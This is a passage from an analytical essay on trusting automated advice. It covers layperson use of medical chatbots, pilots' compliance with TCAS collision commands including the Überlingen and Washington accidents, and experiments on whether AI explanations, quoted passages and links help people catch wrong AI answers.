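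A large Chinese trial was better designed to answer the question. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes a plan to randomly assign people to the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine, and to compare their decisions with their first guesses and with the chatbot's decisions when used alone. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registry entry, reports that 6,360 people had taken part by July 2025. Repeating the comparison with a 2026 model would show whether the gap has narrowed. The results above can't show this, because they come from studies that either tested a model without the public or didn't measure where people decided to go.

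### What people would otherwise do

Few people who ask a chatbot about a headache at midnight could ask a doctor instead, so a chatbot that is worse than a doctor could still be worth using if it is better than a search engine or a guess. Studies that compare chatbots only with doctors can't show whether it is. Bean and colleagues included a control group who did what they would otherwise do. That group named relevant conditions more often than the chatbot users and chose where to go about equally well.

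Chatbots could have made people slightly better or slightly worse at choosing where to seek care, the decision that matters most. With 600 answers in each group, the margin of error on the difference is nearly six percentage points either way. For this decision, Bean and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude on their project page that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. Even without a clear benefit on this decision, people who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions.

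The alternative to a chatbot also depends on where people live. Many in the control group ended up on the NHS website, which offers free advice written for the public. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes online health information more generally as fragmented, inconsistent and hard for laypeople to evaluate, and says searches can highlight severe but unlikely conditions. A chatbot might compare better in a country without a good public website.

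Programs built specifically to assess symptoms may also do better. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of what patients intended to do and what care they received. Using such a program reduced patients' uncertainty and led them to use care more appropriately.

### Checks that a patient can make

Patients can check statements about their own bodies even though they can't check a diagnosis. The interview questions in *SymptomAI* covered where the symptom is, when it began, how bad it is, how often it comes, what makes it better or worse, and what risk factors the person has. A patient can answer all of these in the first message, even if the chatbot doesn't ask. Patients should also leave out reassurances. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* cites earlier work in which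 models recommended less urgent care when the prompt said that family or friends weren't worried.

A fuller description makes good advice more likely, but the patient still can't tell from it whether a particular reply is right. A reason tied to the patient's own symptoms can help them judge. If a chatbot bases its advice mainly on a trip to Saudi Arabia, a patient who mentioned the trip in passing can see that the chatbot has focused on the wrong thing. The headache case shows the limit of this check, because a migraine could explain everything the first participant had reported. The patient needs to look for symptoms missing from the reason, including any they never typed.

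One participant in the Oxford-led experiment appears to have deliberately held back some information and later used it to test the conditions the chatbot suggested. If a chatbot says that gallstones often cause pain after fatty meals, and the patient has had exactly that pain without mentioning it, the match is evidence for gallstones, because a wrong suggestion would be less likely to fit. The method is risky in an emergency, since the patient might hold back an important detail, such as that the symptoms began suddenly. Anyone who tries it should give the chatbot the full story before acting on its advice.

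A trial registered as *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* began recruiting in Pakistan in July 2026. One group uses a version of GPT-4o that asks questions first and then lists possible conditions, roughly how likely each is, and where to seek care, with brief reasons. The other group uses ordinary GPT-4o. If the first group does better, the trial won't show which of these changes helped, and 220 participants may be too few to detect a modest effect.

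Warning signs that should change the decision are probably the most useful addition. Suppose that missing an emergency is 49 times as bad as making a needless trip to hospital. Under the acceptance rule, a patient should then stay at home only if that advice is more than 98% likely to be right, but should go to hospital if there is even a 2% chance of an emergency. Now suppose that a chatbot's advice to stay at home is right 95% of the time, and that a list of warning signs fits 80% of the emergencies and 10% of the harmless cases. Out of 1,000 people whom the chatbot advises to stay at home:

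| | Has a warning sign | Has none | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Emergency | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Share that is harmless | 70% | 98.8% | 95% |

Without the list, all 1,000 people should go to hospital, whereas with it only the 135 with a warning sign should go and the rest can stay at home. These figures are invented, and real lists vary in how many emergencies they catch. But a patient needs no medical knowledge to recognise that a headache came on suddenly after seeing that sign on a list. The list should come from a health service, because a chatbot that has mistaken a bleed for a migraine may give the warning signs for migraine.

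## Cockpit collision warnings: trust settled before the decision

A list of warning signs helps patients because doctors have already decided which symptoms call for a trip to hospital. Airline pilots rely on similar preparation when a computer warns them of a collision. They hear a command to climb or descend and have about five seconds to respond, often in cloud or darkness and without having seen the other aircraft. The command comes without an explanation, and pilots must obey it unless doing so would endanger the flight. Aviation authorities made most of the decision years earlier, when they tested the system and wrote the rule. Pilots have also trained for this situation, unlike the volunteers who followed a robot during a mock fire.

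### From radio signal to command

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of air traffic control. Large airliners generally have to carry the version called TCAS II, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its report on an accident near Washington. It works as follows:

1. *Interrogation.* TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply automatically. The replies give each aircraft's distance and altitude, but only a rough direction.
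2. *Time to closest approach.* TCAS estimates this by dividing the distance by the closing speed. Two jets closing at 900 knots cover 12 nautical miles in 48 seconds. Time alone would be a poor guide when aircraft converge slowly, since one that is 0.3 miles away and closing at 20 knots is still 54 seconds off. TCAS therefore also reacts to short distances.
3. *Traffic advisory.* Pilots hear "Traffic, traffic" between 20 and 48 seconds before closest approach, according to the *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022). They should look for the other aircraft and prepare for a command, but not manoeuvre yet.
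4. *Resolution advisory.* If the danger grows, TCAS issues a command such as "Climb, climb". Red and green arcs on an instrument show which vertical speeds to avoid and which to aim for. TCAS II never commands a turn.
5. *Coordination.* If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two computers exchange messages so that one crew goes up and the other down.
6. *Response.* The first command assumes that the crew will act within 5 seconds. If TCAS strengthens or reverses the command, the crew has 2.5 seconds. Once the aircraft are moving apart, pilots hear "Clear of conflict".

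TCAS doesn't take into account the controller's instructions or the crew's intentions, and it can't detect an aircraft without a transponder. On most aircraft the pilots fly the avoidance manoeuvre themselves, although *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* notes that Airbus offers an automatic response.

### Testing a command before anyone hears it

Real collisions are too rare to measure how well TCAS works, so researchers use radar recordings to build an *encounter model*, a statistical description of the speeds, angles, turns and climb rates of aircraft as they approach each other. They draw a very large number of random encounters from the model and simulate each one both with and without TCAS. The *risk ratio* is the collision risk with TCAS divided by the risk without it.

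Suppose 100,000 simulated encounters lead to 500 collisions without the system. With it, 40 of those collisions still happen, and the commands cause 10 new ones in encounters that would have ended safely. The risk ratio is (40 + 10)/500 = 0.10, so the system removes 90% of the risk. But a pilot who hears "climb" can't tell from the word whether the command will cause a collision.

The example also shows why researchers need so many encounters. With only 1,000, they would expect five collisions without the system and half a collision with it, too few to distinguish a good system from a mediocre one.

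A pilot who knows nothing about the situation except the command should follow it if the risk ratio is well below 1. This applies the rule that a user who can't tell one result from another should accept all of them or none. The ratio is also a strong form of what Goldman called appraisal by other experts, because specialists have tested the system on the task the pilot needs it for.

However, the ratio applies only to the conditions in the model, including the pilots' behaviour. After the Washington accident, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory ran simulations for the NTSB in which every pilot obeyed the first command after five seconds and later ones after three, although real pilots are less reliable.

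### ACAS X and its computed table

The rules that TCAS II follows were written by people. In its successor, ACAS X, the commands come from a table that a computer works out in advance. The developers describe an encounter by the height difference between the aircraft, their two climb rates, the time to closest approach and any command already in force. They assign a huge cost to a collision and small costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing a command. A program then works backwards from the moment of closest approach, using this equation:

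Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total cost of giving command a in situation s, and c(s, a) is the immediate cost. The sum covers the situations s′ that might follow, each weighted by its probability, and assumes the system will choose the command with the lowest expected cost from then on. "No command" is one of the options. In flight, the system estimates the current situation, looks up the expected cost of each command and picks the command with the lowest.

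If the penalty is 1,000,000 for a collision and 100 for a command, a command is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a collision by more than 1 in 10,000. With 40 possible values for each of the first four quantities, the table has 40 × 40 × 40 × 40 = 2.56 million situations for every command already in force.

No pilot could retrace such a calculation, but a pilot with five seconds can't work through the rules of TCAS II either. The change therefore mainly affects the engineers, who can no longer review the logic line by line. They can still run the same simulated encounters through both systems and compare the results. According to studies cited by the NTSB, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improves safety by 20% and gives 65% fewer alerts.

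The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, adopted provisions for ACAS X in March 2022 (*Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*). European regulators accepted ACAS Xa only in 2025, and no aircraft was using it in service when the NTSB published its report in January 2026.

### Two orders over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died. Both aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet under the control of Zurich, where one controller was working while a colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

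| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins an order to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew starts down; TCAS command to climb | TCAS command to descend |
| 21:34:58 | | Crew starts down |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS command to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
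| 21:35:24 | TCAS command to climb faster | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev crew noticed that the two orders conflicted. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The pilot at the controls then pulled back a little, and the descent stopped getting steeper. After the controller repeated the order, the pilot pushed forward again.

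The controller had given a reason for the order, "crossing traffic", while TCAS had given none. The reason was true and matched the aircraft the crew had been watching on their display. But TCAS was responding to the same aircraft, so the reason didn't indicate which order was right.

The controller later said the other aircraft was at two o'clock, ahead and to the right, but the copilot could see it on the left. This discrepancy might have helped the crew more, since it could have warned them that the controller was mistaken. It could also have meant that there was a second aircraft on the right, and they had less than half a minute to work out which.

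MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the BFU's finding that both crews would have survived if they had obeyed TCAS. They would probably also have survived if both had relied only on the controller, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below it when their paths crossed. The planes collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

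A crew that disobeys TCAS can make the command in the other cockpit dangerous, whereas someone who sends a bad translation doesn't make other people's translations worse. A crew that judges slightly better than the computer on average may still do harm by acting on its own judgement, because the other crew can't predict what it will do.

### One rule and a new version

The Tupolev crew had no clear rule to follow. The BFU found that regulations and instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. MiGFlug notes that the TCAS Pilot's Guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller's instructions took priority. The BFU asked ICAO to give TCAS priority. Japanese investigators made the same request after two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided in 2001. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, and resolution advisories now take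 precedence over a controller's instructions.

A rule that always favoured the controller would also have prevented mixed responses. Following TCAS is the better rule because the two computers can coordinate within seconds, whereas a controller may be late because they have missed the conflict. Under current guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, pilots should follow the TCAS command even if it contradicts the controller, and inform the controller immediately. In 2002 the Boeing's crew reported their descent only 13 seconds before the collision.

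Engineers also changed the software. At Überlingen both aircraft were descending, and TCAS never reversed either command. Version 7.1 improves the logic for reversing a command in such "vertical chase" situations, according to the FAA, the US aviation regulator. If one crew keeps descending against its command, TCAS can switch the other crew's command to a climb. This makes it less dangerous when a crew breaks the rule to comply.

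Version 7.1 also replaced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old phrase always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but the wording didn't make that clear, and EASA, the European regulator, had examined cases in which pilots responded incorrectly. Pilots had to learn the new phrase but not the new reversal logic, since they see only the command it produces.

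Aircraft took years to receive these changes. EUROCONTROL's *Overview of ACAS II* (2014) gives deadlines of December 2015 for all aircraft covered by the European rule and January 2017 for all units under ICAO's standards. The airliner in the Washington accident still had version 7.0 in 2025, but the NTSB considered the difference between versions irrelevant to its simulations.

### How often pilots obey

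Pilots comply with resolution advisories much less often than the rule requires. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski examined pilots' responses using radar data from nine million flight hours in Europe. They classed 38% of the advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, the pilots did not follow the command or flew the opposite way. IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' association, puts the share who flew the opposite way at 34%.

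Part of the problem is that pilots respond slowly. Drozdowski and Michalski found much better compliance 12 seconds after the command, though pilots still flew almost a third of the manoeuvres incorrectly. The system allows five seconds, so a late response can be a serious failure.

Pilots report a better record. In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, summarised in EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, pilots said they had not followed 15% of the commands. They may forget or not notice their lapses, and may count a slow or weak response as compliance. Even when researchers watch pilots directly, the result depends on how they measure compliance. In the simulated flights in Pritchett and Fleming's *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (2013), pilots complied for 96.6% of the time that a command was active, but complied fully in only 68% of the runs.

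Much of the benefit shown in simulations can be lost when pilots don't follow commands. In the worked example, the risk ratio is 0.10. If an ignored command leaves the risk unchanged and pilots follow 85% of commands, the ratio rises to 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.235. If they follow 38%, it is 0.658, so the system removes about a third of the risk instead of the nine-tenths it would remove if pilots followed every command. The risk could be higher still if some pilots fly opposite to the command. But pilots may ignore commands mostly when the danger is small, in which case these figures are too pessimistic.

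The most common reason in the survey for not following a command, accounting for 45% of cases, was that the pilots had seen the other aircraft. This is a plausibility check on the command, but it fails if the pilot has picked out the wrong aircraft, which will look harmless whether or not the command is justified. FlightGlobal reports a warning from the pilots' association IFALPA that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one on the TCAS display.

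In guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA says some pilots hesitate to follow a TCAS command because they don't want to leave the height assigned by the controller or fear an inquiry afterwards. It adds that a crew that doesn't respond takes responsibility for staying clear of the other aircraft. TCAS also issues commands when nothing is wrong. An aircraft climbing fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft can trigger one even though its crew is about to level off, because TCAS doesn't take the planned level-off into account.

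Pilots can learn the wrong lesson from experience with such alerts. Suppose only 1 in 1,000 resolution advisories would end in a collision if the pilot did nothing. A pilot could then ignore 30 of them over a career and still have a 97% chance of avoiding a collision. Each safe outcome would seem to confirm the pilot's judgement. Yet if a collision is a million times as bad as a needless climb, following the command is worthwhile even when the chance of preventing a collision is just over one in a million.

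Training is a better source of trust here than personal experience, but it has gaps. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots practise the less common commands, such as a climb through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time. About 5% of the pilots who had not followed a command had had no TCAS training in the previous five years. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, a training programme improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. Taking the decision away from pilots would not solve every problem, because an automatic response, though it increased full compliance overall, greatly reduced it for commands to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

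### A warning without a command near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. About 19 seconds earlier, the jet's collision avoidance system, TCAS II, had announced "Traffic, traffic" when the aircraft were one nautical mile apart and closing at about 200 knots. No command followed, because TCAS II issues none to a descending aircraft less than 900 feet above the ground, and the jet was at 448 feet.

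The limit was introduced because, in early versions of TCAS, aircraft waiting on the ground set off commands in the cockpits of aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to reduce these false alarms, but nobody lowered the limit. The NTSB concluded that TCAS had worked as designed, but that this design made it ineffective in this situation.

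The crew had learned not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. They were supposed to look for the other aircraft, but they were turning towards a short runway at night, and "Traffic, traffic" gave no indication of where to look. They noticed the helicopter about one second before impact. When investigators recreated the approach in a simulator, one captain spent five seconds searching for the traffic, found the aircraft was now too high and abandoned the landing. Both pilots in that simulator crew rated their workload at 7 out of 10, which meant it was no longer tolerable.

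The absence of a command is some evidence that nearby traffic isn't an immediate threat, but only above the 900-foot limit, because TCAS never gives commands below it. A crew therefore needs to know whether TCAS can give commands, and the display does show when it can give only traffic advisories. But when investigators asked five of the airline's pilots about the limits, only one knew the height at which commands stop.

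The helicopter had no collision warning system. Its instructor pilot twice reported the jet in sight to the controller without having positively identified it. When the controller first pointed out the jet, it was one of five aircraft approaching in the dark. IFALPA warns about this mistake, although here the pilots had no computer command to weigh against what they saw.

In Lincoln Laboratory's simulations of the accident, lowering the limit for TCAS commands to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 65%, and ACAS Xa with the same limit reduced it by more than 90%. With its present limit, ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but still no command. These figures come from variations on a single encounter and assume that pilots obey. They don't show how many needless commands a lower limit would cause during ordinary landings, so the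 NTSB asked the FAA to study the change before requiring it.

### What this kind of trust needs

Pilots can trust TCAS in advance because its task is narrow. It handles one danger with a short list of commands, so testers can define success and count failures. A general-purpose AI system accepts almost any question, from headaches to bank loans, and a good record on one kind of question gives little assurance about another.

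Testers also know a good deal about the conditions in which pilots use TCAS, because radar records how aircraft encounter each other. A company that runs a chatbot can collect the questions people ask, but often can't find out whether the answers were right or what people did with them. Without that information, nobody can calculate a comparable risk ratio for the system as a whole. Aviation's estimates are imperfect too, because simulated pilots behave differently from real ones, but investigators can discover the differences from flight recorders and radar data.

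Of these requirements, general-purpose AI comes closest to meeting outside testing, since researchers independent of the developers do test these models. The tests are most useful when they include the people who will use the system. The medical chatbots sometimes did well on exam questions about a condition even when most of their users got that condition wrong. Testing TCAS without considering how pilots respond would be a similar mistake.

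Most chatbot users have had no training in handling wrong answers and have no rule for when to rely on an answer. A general warning to check important answers is nearly the opposite of the TCAS rule, and it doesn't help people who can't check. Copying the TCAS rule without the training and testing behind it would be worse. "Always comply" makes sense for a command whose risk ratio is known to be low, but following that rule for untested answers would mean relying on them too much.

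An organisation could still create the missing conditions for one use. A hospital might allow a fixed version of a model to sort one kind of referral, test it on past cases with known outcomes, train the staff and specify when they must not use it. The trust would then apply to that version in that role, and any update would need new tests. The time this takes may be the hardest part to copy. Engineers completed the technical standard for ACAS Xa in 2018, and more than seven years later no airline was flying with it.

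## Answers drawn from documents: which explanations let people check

Pilots can follow a TCAS command without checking it because other people have tested the system. Someone who uses an AI tool to pull facts out of a long report usually has no such tests to rely on, but can check the tool's answer against the report. Reading the whole report would defeat the purpose of using the tool, so an explanation can help only if it makes checking the answer less work than finding it from scratch.

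### Mazes with four exits

This idea grew out of a series of maze experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Across the experiments, 731 people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall.

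On grids of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, the line through the maze made no measurable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On a 50 × 50 grid, people accepted wrong exits less often when they had the line. Solving a small maze takes little more effort than checking a line through it. In a large maze, finding the way is slow, but following a line to see whether it hits a wall is quick.

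Participants who got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") had to match it to the maze square by square. They accepted wrong exits more often than people who saw it as a line, and about as often as people who saw no explanation. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People were also more careful when a right answer paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

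The acceptance rule leads to a similar conclusion for someone who can't solve the task at all. Suppose that a check costs k in time and effort and always separates right results from wrong ones. Accepting every result unchecked has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)L. Checking first and discarding the failures has an expected value of pB − k. Checking is therefore better than accepting everything when

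k < (1 − p)L.

If the program is right 80% of the time and a wrong result loses 4 points, a check is worth making if it takes less than 0.8 points' worth of effort. If the program is right 98% of the time, the limit falls to 0.08. As programs improve, people will have good reason to skip checks unless checking takes less effort.

Mazes suit this theory unusually well because everybody knows that a route can't go through a wall, and Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that every wrong explanation had this error. But a layperson may see nothing wrong with a false explanation of a legal or medical answer.

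### When an explanation allows a check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They collected 29 comparisons from published studies and looked at whether people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In five comparisons, the explanations let people check the answer, and all five teams did better. In the other 24, the explanations did not, and 21 of those teams failed to do better. The remaining three teams did better, but so did people who were given only the AI's answer and a confidence score. The pattern is very clear, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed a check.

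The same type of explanation, such as a highlighted passage, can let people check an answer in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that gives his birthplace in a reliable encyclopaedia, the reader needs nothing else. But when an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the reviewer may still go on to call the film terrible. The reader would have to read the whole review to find out, which the AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

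Some explanations can prove an answer right but can't prove it wrong. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They argue that showing a path to one exit would hardly help someone check the answer, but showing the shortest path to each of the three would. Similarly, a quoted sentence can show that an article mentions a particular danger, but not that the AI has listed all the dangers in the article.

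An explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI reached its answer to help someone decide whether to accept that answer. An AI might guess Einstein's birthplace and only afterwards find a sentence in a document that states it, and a reader could still use that sentence to confirm the answer. But doctors can't confirm a diagnosis from a heat map on a heart trace, even if the map accurately shows how the program reached it.

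### Checking facts taken from an article

In March 2026, Irons, Cooper and colleagues at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, compared three ways of helping people check extracted facts. They gave 162 Americans three news articles about the conservation of threatened animals and a table of answers that an AI had taken from the articles. The table listed where each study took place, what technology the scientists used, what threatened the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Participants marked each of the 15 answers as correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

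The wrong answers looked reasonable. One article reported that feeding the predators of a rare grouse had cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer instead described a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. Nobody could spot that error without information from the article.

Each participant had one source of help:

- *The full article*, as a searchable PDF.
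- *Three passages*, which a search program chose because their words best matched the answer.
- *An AI explanation* of why the answer was correct or, sometimes, why it wasn't.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
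| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The two estimated rows are calculated from the rows above them, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. If A is the share of answers judged correctly and C is the share accepted, the acceptance rate for wrong answers is (0.3 − A + C)/0.6. For the AI explanation, this gives (0.3 − 0.808 + 0.865)/0.6, or about 0.60, so participants caught about 40% of the errors. Irons and colleagues confirm that this group caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups.

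Overall accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, but the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was about 65 percentage points with the article or the passages and only about 39 with the AI explanation. If accepting a right answer gains 1 point and accepting a wrong one loses 4, then 100 answers would result in a net gain of about 32 points with the article, a gain of about 36 with the passages, and a loss of about 3 with the explanation. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy, confidence and speed would miss this difference and might choose the explanation because it was fastest.

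The explanation saved nearly 8 seconds per answer compared with the passages. Over 100 answers, that saves about 13 minutes but leaves about 12 more errors undetected. Whether the time saved is worthwhile depends on how the answers are used.

Participants who saw the explanations trusted them no more than others trusted the article or the passages, but they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the others did. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who kept accepting its answers may have concluded that it was accurate. This would be inductive trust based on a faulty record, because many of the apparent successes were errors that the participants had missed.

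The researchers used the same model to write the answers and the explanations, and their prompt told it to justify the answers. According to the instructions, however, a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. When the model rejected a wrong answer despite the prompt, the researchers kept that explanation. The result is therefore good evidence against explanations written to support an answer. An AI told to look for errors, or to give the case both for and against, might have helped more.

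Participants who saw the passages accepted too few answers (64.7%, significantly below the 70% that were right). Irons and colleagues suspect that people rejected an answer when the passages didn't contain enough to confirm it. A search can miss the relevant paragraph, so a lack of support is weaker evidence against an answer than a clear contradiction.

### Answers that combine several facts

Irons and colleagues also compared simple answers, such as a location, with lists and summaries. This analysis was exploratory, so the results are preliminary. The type of help did not measurably affect accuracy on simple answers. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the AI explanation. They were also more accurate than people with the passages, but that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

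Reliance followed a similar pattern. On lists and summaries, people given the AI explanation accepted far more answers than the other two groups, and people given the passages accepted the fewest. A summary contains several claims, and the support for them may be spread over the whole article, so it is easier to accept a fluent explanation than to look for all the support.

The full article was short enough to read in a few minutes. With a 200-page report, retrieved passages would save much more time, but they would also be much more likely to leave out something important. A reader could use passages to check names, places and single figures, and read the relevant chapter to check a summary.

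Two features of the experiment make its figures less typical of everyday use. Irons and colleagues replaced participants who often skipped the supporting information, so the results describe people who looked at it. All 15 of the AI's original answers were also correct, so the researchers had to ask the model for plausible wrong ones. Errors that arise naturally could be easier or harder to notice.

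### Better scores without better judgement

In the experiment with the articles, overall accuracy did not reflect a large difference in how well people separated right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy can also rise without people getting better at this, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) showed. In that experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from the photographs, from the specifications and from both together. The combined advice was right for 75% of the cars.

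Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejection of wrong advice (40.0% without them and 37.7% with them) did not measurably change. The overall score is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often the AI is right:

- Without explanations: 0.75 × 69.9 + 0.25 × 40.0 = 62.4%
- With explanations: 0.75 × 74.6 + 0.25 × 37.7 = 65.4%

With an AI that was right only 25% of the time, the same rates would give 47.5% without explanations and 46.9% with them. The benefit of explanations came largely from following an AI that was usually right.

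Some participants also saw the separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications. When these agreed, seeing them made participants more likely to accept right advice (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but less likely to reject wrong advice (25.0%, down from 37.5%). The overall score rose by nearly four points, even though the gap between how often participants accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice shrank from 8.3 points to 5.0. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference.

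The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the AI was right, but people treated it as confirmation. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they were no more independent than two followers of Goldman's guru. In a real product, disagreement might well predict errors, but users would need to be told this.

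Always following the AI would have scored 75%, while the best group scored 66.9%. People could therefore score higher just by following the AI more often, so a higher score after adding explanations isn't enough to show that the explanations work as a check. Fok and Weld would call it appropriate to follow an adviser who can be expected to do better, even when the adviser turns out to be wrong.

### Evidence that is one click away

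Quoted passages can help only people who read them. In *Show me the evidence*, published in January 2026, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues studied what people consult when they can choose. Their experiment is reprinted in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the source of the figures on trust and reliance at the start.

The 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict of true or false and a percentage showing how certain the AI was. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as people had used to build it. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or decide that more research was needed. They could also click to open two pieces of evidence. For the windmill claim, the evidence included the original version of a misquoted remark, according to which a windmill on a good site could generate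 that much energy in three years or less. A reader can see that this contradicts the claim without knowing any engineering.

Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Only three of them never opened any. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no further explanation:

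| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

People with a written explanation opened less of the evidence than the group without one, but their reliance on the AI did not differ measurably. The gap between right and wrong verdicts was 36 to 40 points in all three groups. Participants' comments suggest they used the explanations as summaries and went to the evidence when an explanation seemed inadequate. An explanation may therefore do less harm when the evidence is beside it. Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't confirm this or show how much the evidence itself changed reliance.

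Participants used 62.6% of the verdicts that the AI stated with high certainty and 46.5% of those it stated with low certainty. They couldn't have known it, but their caution about low-certainty verdicts was of no use, because the researchers had balanced the material so that high-certainty verdicts were right no more often than the others.

Participants also looked for signs of quality in the evidence. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. Numbers are easy to include in an unreliable document, so they could easily mislead a reader who knows nothing about the subject.

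### Links, contradictions and detail

Many AI products give links instead of showing the evidence beside the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links and written explanations separately. They first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. These people looked for sources and became suspicious when the answers contradicted themselves. The researchers then gave 308 people difficult questions with prepared answers attributed to an imaginary model called Theta. Some answers were wrong, and each came with an explanation, links, both or neither.

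Explanations made people more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. Links increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. Both aids made people more confident in their final answer, so confidence didn't indicate which aid was better.

Warren and colleagues report that participants in that experiment clicked on a link only 22% to 28% of the time, and suspect that links may have worked mainly by making answers seem more credible. That could explain why people accepted more right answers, but it doesn't explain as well why they accepted fewer wrong ones, since added credibility should make wrong answers more convincing too. At least some participants probably learned something from the linked pages, or from seeing which pages were linked.

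About a quarter of people clicked links, while nearly everyone opened evidence on the same screen. This difference fits the argument that people check less when checking takes more effort, since following a link means leaving the task, waiting for a page and finding the relevant sentence. The comparison is rough, however, because Warren and colleagues had asked their participants to assess a fact-checking system, which would make them more inclined to look at evidence.

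Links also have to lead to pages that support the answer. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made statements that their sources did not support. Readers who don't open the links can be misled into trusting such statements.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained statements that couldn't all be true. People relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or no explanation. Kim and colleagues used contradictions that the AI systems had produced naturally, so the questions with contradictory explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways.

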